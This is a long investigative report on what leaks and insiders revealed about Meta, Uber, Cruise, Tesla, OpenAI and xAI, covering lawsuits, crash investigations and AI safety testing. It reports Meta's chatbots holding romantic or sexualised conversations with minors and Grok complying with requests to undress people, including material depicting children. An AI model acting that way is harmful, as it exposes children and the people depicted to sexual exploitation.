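Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations between bots and minors but also rejected parental controls. Part of the evidence is an exchange between two unnamed employees, one of whom wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the feature off. A colleague's account of a decision is weaker evidence than a written order from Zuckerberg would be. Stone said that the state's portrayal was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

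### Revenue from scam advertisements

In November 2025 Horwitz published another story based on Meta's internal documents, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. The documents came from the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, according to a separate estimate.

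According to the same documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability that they were committing fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more for ads, to discourage them. But an advertiser with an estimated 90% chance of being a fraudster could still reach users, and Meta earned more from each ad it sold him. In the first half of 2025, managers also told the team responsible for vetting advertisers not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue.

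Stone said that the documents presented "a selective view" of Meta's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a corrected figure. He denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit, and said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% over 18 months. Stone may well be right about the estimate, which nobody outside Meta can check. But his objection does not affect the 95% threshold, which was a rule Meta had chosen, not an estimate.

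Anyone who used Facebook could see that it carried scams, and officials had already detected the problem. Britain's payments regulator had found that more payment scams began on Meta's platforms than on any other company's, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating advertisements for financial scams, according to the leaked documents. The leak added information about Meta's incentives, above all that the company had estimated the revenue at stake and limited how much of it the enforcement team could give up. Later in November, Hawley and Blumenthal asked the commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate.

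### New Mexico's child safety case

New Mexico won two very large judgments against Meta in 2026, in separate lawsuits. The first began with the state's own investigation, which used black-box testing and needed no leak. When Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued in December 2023, he said his office had created decoy accounts for users aged 14 and younger and that these accounts had received a stream of sexually explicit images, according to Axios' *New Mexico sues Meta alleging child sexual abuse protection failures* (2023). The images arrived even when the supposed child had shown no interest in such material, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* explains.

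The state also had internal evidence within six weeks of suing. In January 2024 it removed redactions from its complaint, revealing employees' messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021. According to Fortune (2024), these showed that Meta knew adult strangers could contact children on Instagram. Six weeks is early for ordinary discovery, so the state may have obtained the records through a demand it made before suing.

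New Mexico needed Meta's internal records because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state deliberately based its case on Meta's design choices and public statements instead. Evidence of what a company believed when it made a statement helps prove that the statement was deceptive. Before the trial, Torrez told News From The States that the most important evidence would be internal discussions and memos, including one in which Meta's researchers estimated about half a million instances of child exploitation a day.

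Much of the state's investigation never reached the jury. Meta largely succeeded in excluding information about the state's inquiry into child sexual abuse material, according to MLex's *Meta defense in New Mexico trial rebuts 'marketplace for predators' allegation*. *New Mexico won't use analytics witnesses against Meta* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the state also dropped its witnesses from an analytics firm after the court penalised it for failing to disclose discovery material. The case began with undercover testing but relied mainly on internal documents, former employees and experts, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes the evidence similarly.

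In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. Meta argued that it had disclosed the risks and deceived nobody.

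A second phase, without a jury, considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. In August, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) held that Meta had done so. Judge Bryan Biedscheid relied on several internal records. In a 2019 test of inappropriate contact on Instagram, Meta's staff found that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

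The judgment cites these records by exhibit number and does not trace how each one reached the state. Meta was probably legally compelled to produce most of them, since Torrez described such documents as hidden from the public for years. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director who had already spoken publicly about Instagram's risks to teenagers, also testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including people whose interest was "little girls".

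Meta had pointed to its regular public reports on how much content broke its rules. Biedscheid found that they did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert for the state, testified that the reports measured Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems were. A company that detects few problems can therefore report low numbers even when problems are common.

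The internal records were much better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm it had caused. To assess the harm, Judge Biedscheid relied on doctors, school staff and state health surveys. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes such problems. Biedscheid rejected their approach as too restrictive. However, Ward's estimate depends on survey data adjusted only for other factors the survey recorded. It also covers all social media, and the judge accepted that New Mexico's teenagers used YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms.

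He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He based the amount on five years of spending, not the 15 that the state's expert had proposed, and reduced it because other companies shared responsibility. Meta must also stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, limit minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, and report on its compliance twice a year.

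Biedscheid remarked on Meta's "exasperated surprise" that young people did not use its chatbots as instructed, after the company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers got around its other safeguards. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its bots. This goes further than the deletion Meta made after Reuters' questions, because the state can now return to court if the bots still have such interactions. The findings about chatbots cite expert testimony on how people misuse them, not the leaked standards.

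Haugen's documents had made Meta's ranking formula famous five years earlier, and the court had found the platforms harmful, but the judge refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He also refused to appoint an independent child safety monitor.

Meta said it would appeal both the verdict (Fortune, 2026) and the August ruling. According to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the company can ask to postpone payment until a court hears the appeal, but would owe interest if it lost.

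### The $25 billion privacy case

The other lawsuit, which New Mexico filed in 2021, grew out of a leak at a different company. In 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, gave journalists documents about its use of Facebook users' data. The data came from a personality quiz that about 270,000 people had taken. The quiz also collected information about their friends, and the state's lawyers told jurors that it had exposed the data of more than 87 million people, News From The States reported.

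Wylie's documents could show what Cambridge Analytica had done with the data, but not what Facebook's executives believed when they reassured the public. The state's evidence of those beliefs came from internal emails and video depositions (recorded testimony under oath) of Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) describes how Judge Francis Mathew used such evidence. Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Before one privacy change, Zuckerberg had written privately that users should have a chance to change their settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

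In September 2026 the jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The false statements, made between 2010 and 2021, covered privacy, misinformation, hate speech and equal enforcement of the rules. The cross-check leak was also about equal enforcement, so Haugen's documents may have helped the state's lawyers decide what to ask for. However, the known evidence at trial was mainly emails and depositions.

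The size of the penalty depends on an unusual way of counting violations. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) explains that the jury's total of almost 43.9 million violations reflects the statements and their expected audiences, or about 1.7 million people per statement. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to about $219.5 billion, which Mathew reduced to $25 billion in October. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion. It argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. In the summer, Meta had paid $459 million to settle with 46 other states and two territories.

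Meta told ABC News it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026), and its chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years, during which interest will add about $10.3 million a day.

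## What did leaks reveal about self-driving and driver-assistance systems?

Judge Biedscheid had to rely on surveys and expert estimates to decide how much harm Meta had done in New Mexico. A car crash is easier to investigate because police attend it, witnesses film it and the car records its speed, braking and steering. The United States also has two agencies that specialise in this evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand data from manufacturers and press them to recall cars. Regulators therefore usually have much better records on car crashes than on chatbots or news feeds, and a leak about cars has to add to those records.

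The leaks involved self-driving cars that Uber and Cruise were developing, and Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Self-driving cars are meant to do all the driving, although Uber still put a human operator behind the wheel during tests. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when it fails.

### Robbie Miller's email at Uber

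On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent an email to the head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers. According to The Information, which later published it, he wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. He also complained that operators lacked proper training and kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his claim that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February". Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he wanted Uber to put a second person back in each car.

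Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Miller left Uber that month, and his email became public in December. The Information checked the email's claims with current and former employees (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*).

Much of this was already public by December. Within a week of the crash, the New York Times had used about 100 pages of Uber's internal documents to report that the cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles between human interventions, and that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. In May the NTSB had disclosed that the cars could not brake in an emergency while the computer was driving. The email revealed that seven senior people had received a written warning before anyone died.

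The NTSB published its full findings in November 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, which explains the crash in far more detail than a manager's email could. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out where she was going. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

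The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. It planned only a gradual slowdown after that, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo had fitted to the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

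The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Its findings on safety culture closely match Miller's warning. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB concluded that dropping the second operator had removed a safeguard, and Uber went back to two operators when it resumed testing on public roads.

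Two of Miller's other claims are less well supported. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them, so it did sometimes fire people, though it might have caught many more if it had checked more often. Miller's claim of damage "nearly every other day" is harder to reconcile with Uber's records, because it would mean up to 14 cases in February alone and the records listed 37 crashes and incidents over about 18 months. Another vehicle hit Uber's car in 33 of these, and Uber's car hit something in only two. The records covered only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may have counted scrapes during manual driving, so both figures could be accurate. But a reader who took his claim as the software's crash rate would have been badly misled.

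The NTSB worked from vehicle data, company records and interviews, and there is no sign that it needed the leaked email, but it started work only after Herzberg's death. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it tested on public roads, so the executives who received Miller's email were probably the only people who could have acted on it in time. No criminal court has considered what they did with it. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

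### Cruise's missing footage and its safety assessments

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when one of them hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023. Another car had struck her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. Fortune (2024) describes how the taxi stopped, misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and then pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. Cruise at first told some regulators only that the taxi had stopped after hitting her.

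A law firm hired by Cruise later investigated what the company had told officials. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to a summary of the firm's report by the software engineer Dan Luu. Cruise planned to disclose it by playing the full video to officials, but had trouble with its internet connection during the meetings, and its staff did not mention what the officials might have missed. The lawyers did not interview any regulators, so this account comes only from Cruise's side.

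California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department asked Cruise for the complete footage, received it on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000. At least 100 employees knew about the dragging, but none is known to have leaked it. Officials uncovered it by comparing what Cruise had told different agencies.

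On 6 November 2023 The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported on leaked internal safety assessments and chat logs from Cruise, a self-driving car company. Staff had written that the cars needed to tell children from adults so that they could drive more cautiously near children, and that Cruise lacked software that could do this precisely. In one test a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a side mirror at 28 miles per hour. The cars also had trouble detecting large holes in the road. Cruise had estimated that, at its fleet size at the time, one of its cars would drive into an empty construction pit about once a year and into a pit with people in it about once every four years.

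Cruise replied that its cars detected children and took appropriate care around them, but had difficulty classifying them as children. A car can brake for a small pedestrian without knowing her age, but Cruise's own staff wanted extra caution around children because they might run into the road. The company also conceded that in simulations that summer its cars had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the roadside, and said it had fixed this. It estimated the risk of hitting a child at one collision in 300 million miles, and said that none had happened on the road.

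Cruise's driverless cars had covered only a few million miles by then, so the figure of 300 million and the estimates about pits must have been extrapolated rather than based on counts of collisions. The leak showed which hazards worried Cruise's engineers and that the company had kept its cars on the road in the meantime, but not how often anyone would have been hurt.

People in San Francisco already had reasons to suspect such problems. When General Motors still hoped to launch a taxi service in 2019, The Information used interviews and internal data to report that Cruise's cars frequently swerved and hesitated. In October 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into the danger the cars posed to pedestrians. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, one of the public videos at issue showed a car accelerating into a crosswalk that two women and two children were using. NHTSA admitted that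 it did not know how many such incidents there had been, and emails from the San Francisco mayor's office indicated that people had no easy way to report them.

The Intercept seems to have been the first outside Cruise to learn of the assessments, so this leak does better than Miller's email on both tests. But it came two weeks after California had taken the driverless cars off its roads, and later evidence did little to confirm it. The law firm's mandate excluded the safety of the cars, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

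### What the Tesla Files contained

Lukasz Krupski, a service technician who prepared Teslas for delivery near Oslo, told the New York Times that he found he could open sensitive company data by typing search terms into an internal website (the article also ran in the Oman Observer as *Man vs. Musk*, 2023). Tesla dismissed him in December 2021, and in 2022 he passed a large amount of this data to Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper. Some of the material came from a second Tesla employee, who has not come forward.

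Handelsblatt published its first stories in May 2023. *Zu gefährlich für die Straße* ("Too dangerous for the road"; Bender, Dörner and colleagues, 2023) described 100 gigabytes of data in more than 23,000 files. Many files had nothing to do with driving, such as those listing the salaries and home addresses of more than 100,000 current and former employees. The safety material consisted mainly of tables of customer complaints from 2015 to March 2022. The tables included more than 2,400 complaints of cars accelerating by themselves and more than 1,500 of braking problems. The braking complaints included 139 unwanted emergency stops and 383 cases of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. The tables also recorded over 1,000 crashes.

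The reporters spent about six months checking the files. They contacted dozens of customers and employees, all of whom confirmed the entries about themselves. One former manager found that his recorded salary was correct to the cent. The Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology found no sign that the data came from anywhere other than Tesla, though it could not fully rule out a professional forgery. Tesla did not answer the newspaper's 65 questions, but it largely confirmed that the files were genuine when one of its lawyers accused a "disgruntled former employee" of stealing confidential data and demanded that Handelsblatt delete it.

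Two items in the files were more revealing than the complaints. In a presentation from May 2018, an engineer put unintended braking and acceleration in the most serious of ten categories of problem and noted a direct risk to customers' safety, without warning. The files also included instructions that staff who reviewed incidents could pass their findings on to the customer only "VERBALLY" and must not copy the report into an email or text message, according to Los Angeles Times' *Huge Tesla data leak reportedly reveals thousands of safety complaints* (2023). This rule made it harder for an owner to prove a defect, but it does not prove that Tesla was hiding one, because companies that expect lawsuits often limit what their staff put in writing. Staff did not always follow the rule. A Swiss customer who complained of phantom braking received an email telling him that Autopilot was behaving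 "absolutely normally".

### What complaints can and cannot show

Tesla delivered about 2.6 million cars with Autopilot software in the period the tables cover, so there was roughly one acceleration complaint for every 1,100 cars and one braking complaint for every 1,700. These are not failure rates, because the Swiss customer alone complained of about a dozen false stops in ten months, while other drivers will have had a sudden stop and never reported it. The tables contain no equivalent figures for other manufacturers, and nobody outside Tesla can tell what share of all its complaints the tables include.

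Complaints are also unreliable evidence of what caused a problem. NHTSA had examined similar reports of sudden acceleration and in 2021 blamed "driver error", meaning people had pressed the wrong pedal. Bender and colleagues describe a fatal crash in California in which the car's data recorded the accelerator as fully pressed. The official report concluded that the driver had mistaken it for the brake. His daughters dispute this, partly because the data also recorded a brief attempt to brake. An entry in a complaints table would have given either side little evidence for its account.

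NHTSA's later work on Autopilot gives some idea of how many such claims can drop out when they are checked. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 956 Tesla crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA checked them against video, data logs and other records where it could get them. It found that another vehicle was at fault in 165 crashes, that Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash in 81, and that 131 were too unclear to classify, which together removed nearly two-fifths of the total. The leaked complaints had not been checked in a comparable way, though the reporters confirmed that the customers had made them.

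Complaints are better evidence of what a company had heard and when. Tesla's staff had given each type of problem a code number and marked individual cases as closed or unresolved, so the company almost certainly knew about them. Complaints can also point investigators to changes they should examine. In the leaked tables, reports of sudden acceleration became less common after Tesla removed the radar sensor from its cars in May 2021 and relied on cameras alone, while reports of phantom braking began to appear. A mechanic who specialises in Teslas told Handelsblatt that the old radar could stop detecting the car ahead on a tight bend, which would make the Tesla speed up. This explanation is plausible, but only tests on the cars could confirm it.

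Owners had been making the same complaints to the government. NHTSA opened an investigation into phantom braking in February 2022, and by that May it had 758 complaints from American drivers, about twice the number in the leaked tables. Two weeks before Handelsblatt published, Chinese regulators had required Tesla to update the software in about 1.1 million cars because of a risk of unintended acceleration. Officials therefore learned little from the leaked complaints. The engineer's presentation and the rule about verbal answers were new, because no customer could have reported them.

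### Did the leak lead to the recall?

In December 2023, seven months after the first stories about the leak, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change Autopilot's software. *Lukasz Krupski*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, lists the recall among the outcomes of Krupski's disclosures, but it doesn't show that the leak caused the recall.

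The investigation behind the recall was well advanced by the time the stories appeared. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2024), the agency opened it on 13 August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. It moved the investigation to a later stage in June 2022. Handelsblatt itself had a copy of a long list of questions that NHTSA had sent Tesla in August 2022, nine months before the stories appeared.

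The recall also dealt with a different fault from the one Handelsblatt mainly reported, which was cars braking or accelerating when they should not have. NHTSA argued that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention. Investigators found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla had hit something in its path, 13 of them fatal. They could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 it was five seconds or more. Many of the drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks but still braked or steered too late or not at all. Tesla's remedy was meant to keep drivers engaged and make it clearer whether the system was on, so it would not stop cars from braking when they should not.

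NHTSA's account of its evidence doesn't mention a leak. The agency says it demanded data from Tesla and other manufacturers, tested cars, and studied crashes, including 510 that companies had to report under a federal order. MPR News (2025) also credits that order with helping regulators build the case.

Krupski's confidential report to NHTSA may still have made a modest difference. He made it in November 2021, according to AIWI, three months after the investigation began but before the agency moved it to the more advanced stage. He told the New York Times that officials had interviewed him several times, and the agency would not comment. An insider can tell investigators which records exist and what the company calls them, and none of that has to appear in a published finding. There is very little evidence that the newspaper stories led to the recall.

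Tesla's internal records would not have been enough for NHTSA's investigation. The agency found that Tesla learned of crashes automatically only if the car still had a working antenna and a mobile signal, and mostly when an airbag or similar device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no automatic report, so a leak of the company's automatic crash data would not have included them.

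### Later investigations and verdicts

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. That October it began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, after crashes in poor visibility. The agency knew of these crashes from mandatory reports and news stories, according to its summary of the case. In March 2026 it moved this investigation to the stage that usually precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million cars. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes another investigation, opened in October 2025, which covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

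In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing at least 19 times while the buses were stopped for children. Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, recalled its software that December. The district didn't need the company's records to identify the fault because its own cameras had filmed it.

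In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed one pedestrian and injured another while Autopilot was on, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla challenged the verdict. Some of the most important evidence came from the wrecked car rather than from the Tesla Files, which the Los Angeles Times had predicted would probably play a role in lawsuits over deaths. A specialist working for the victims recovered key crash data from the car's Autopilot computer after Tesla had said it could not find the data.

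## What have insiders revealed about frontier AI companies?

The specialist in the Florida case could recover the crash data because the computer was in the car. ChatGPT and its rivals run on computers that their makers control, so outsiders who want to know how a frontier AI company made a decision usually depend on its staff. Staff have mostly given testimony without documents, so the value of each account depends on how close the source was to the events and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

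### OpenAI's shorter safety tests

Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for this work from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but sometimes had less than a week for newer models. A current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

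The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the testing, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One had tested o3, which OpenAI released later that month. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a survey of disclosures by unnamed insiders, reports more of what these sources said. Testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a week of testing might have missed them. OpenAI had also tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. Further training can change a model, so a good result for an early version might not apply to the released one.

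Eight people agreeing is strong evidence that testers had less time, but weaker evidence that the tests missed anything, because OpenAI could have automated work that people used to do by hand. An outsider would need a list of each model's tests and their results, not just testimony, to check for gaps. Even staff may have had incomplete information. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

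When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. This did not answer how long testers now had. OpenAI had published the update four days after the Financial Times story, probably too soon for the story to have prompted it. The update reduced testing further in one respect. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer check models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and planned to handle that risk in other ways.

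AIWI says that METR, an outside organisation that tests frontier models, corroborated the account. METR could confirm how long it was given to test, but not how long OpenAI's own staff had. No regulator could have ordered OpenAI to test for longer. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models began that August, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### Child abuse material in requests to Grok

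Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was already in public use when the company's staff began to talk about it. xAI employs hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs so that engineers can improve them. The tutors therefore see real user requests and how Grok responded, which makes them better placed than most insiders to describe how a product behaves.

In September 2025, xAI workers described their work on the chatbot Grok in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*. Grok had a female avatar that undressed on command and a "spicy" setting for images and video. Twelve current and former workers said they had regularly come across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated material involving the sexual abuse of children, according to Tangermann in Futurism. Staff on "Project Rabbit", which was meant to improve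 Grok's voice, ended up transcribing explicit conversations. One called the recordings "basically audio porn", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI faced internal controversy over 'Project Rabbit'*.

AIWI's summary says that more than 30 workers described requests for child abuse material, but Business Insider interviewed about 30 workers in all. Twelve of them had encountered explicit material of some kind, and the number who had seen material involving children may be lower. AIWI adds that Grok sometimes complied with requests for child abuse material, and that one worker quit because there were so many of them.

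American companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services are legally required to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to AIWI, xAI made no reports in 2024, while other companies made about 67,000 that involved AI. The avatar and the image feature came out in 2025, so the 2024 figure cannot show that xAI failed to report what the workers saw later. The 2025 reports would be a much better test of the workers' account.

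This case differs from OpenAI's testing because authorities already had the power to act. They had also received a warning on 15 August 2025, when a coalition of 15 groups asked enforcement officials to investigate Grok Imagine, the image and video feature, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). The groups' evidence included an xAI employee's statement that the feature could "do nudity". Business Insider's sources made the more serious claim that staff had been seeing child abuse material in their daily work.

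Musk addressed that claim only indirectly, saying in January 2026 that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. His statement and the workers' accounts could both be true if nobody had told him, but that would be a serious failure for a company whose tutors were looking at such material.

### Warnings inside X and xAI

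By then Grok's images had become an international scandal. In December 2025 xAI had built its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network, and users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Working from outside the company and without leaked material, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children.

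In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin used several documents to report what had happened inside the companies beforehand. One was a waiver in which xAI asked staff to agree to work with sexual and violent content that might cause "psychological stress". Two former employees confirmed receiving it. The reporters also obtained and verified source code from Grok's website containing instructions for its companion characters. One character was instructed to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users and to be extremely jealous. Since websites send some of their code to every visitor, the instructions may have been exposed accidentally rather than leaked.

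These documents are good evidence that xAI meant its companions to be sexual and to keep people talking, but the accusation that managers ignored warnings rests on testimony. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking. Two people said that X's safety teams had repeatedly told management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X usually caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, but a newly generated image has no match. Two people said that xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

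One worker on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. This is one person's impression from the requests they saw, so it is much less reliable than a count from xAI's logs. The messages to management would be easier to check. Siddiqui and colleagues quote none of them, but if they exist, a court or regulator could demand them and find out who was warned and when.

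Neither xAI nor X replied to the Post's detailed questions. Some later evidence is consistent with the Post's reporting. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). Kim gave his name, so xAI can challenge his account in court. But his warnings were about discrimination and information on weapons of mass destruction, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, so they support the general claim that xAI neglected safety more than they support the specific claim about images. People familiar with the matter also said that Pentagon staff responsible for AI ethics had sent memos about Grok's safety problems to their superiors, according to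 a news report held by the AI Incident Database.

AIWI credits the Post's story with leading to a French police raid. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, dates the search of X's Paris offices to 3 February, the day after AIWI says the story ran, and describes it as part of an existing investigation. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission had also opened investigations before the Post published. They were responding to publicly visible images. The insiders added evidence that the companies could have foreseen the problem, which would matter if a regulator had to decide whether they had been negligent.

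### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June.

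Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations and passed them to human reviewers, who could involve the police if they saw an immediate risk of serious harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some believed the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it, according to The Standard. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

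The company quickly confirmed much of this, acknowledging the flag and the ban to reporters (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, then wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that human reviewers had considered a referral and had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Her letter does not mention any disagreement among employees. The claim that leaders overruled worried staff, the most disputed part of the story, therefore still depends on insiders. Families suing OpenAI allege more specifically that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

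Investigators already knew about the account when the Journal published, because OpenAI had contacted the police after the attack. But the disclosure was news to the public, and it had an immediate political effect. Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, and ministers said they would legislate if the company did not change its procedures, The Logic reported. O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting.

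She said that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user planning violence might never mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who came back. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after her ban, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public.

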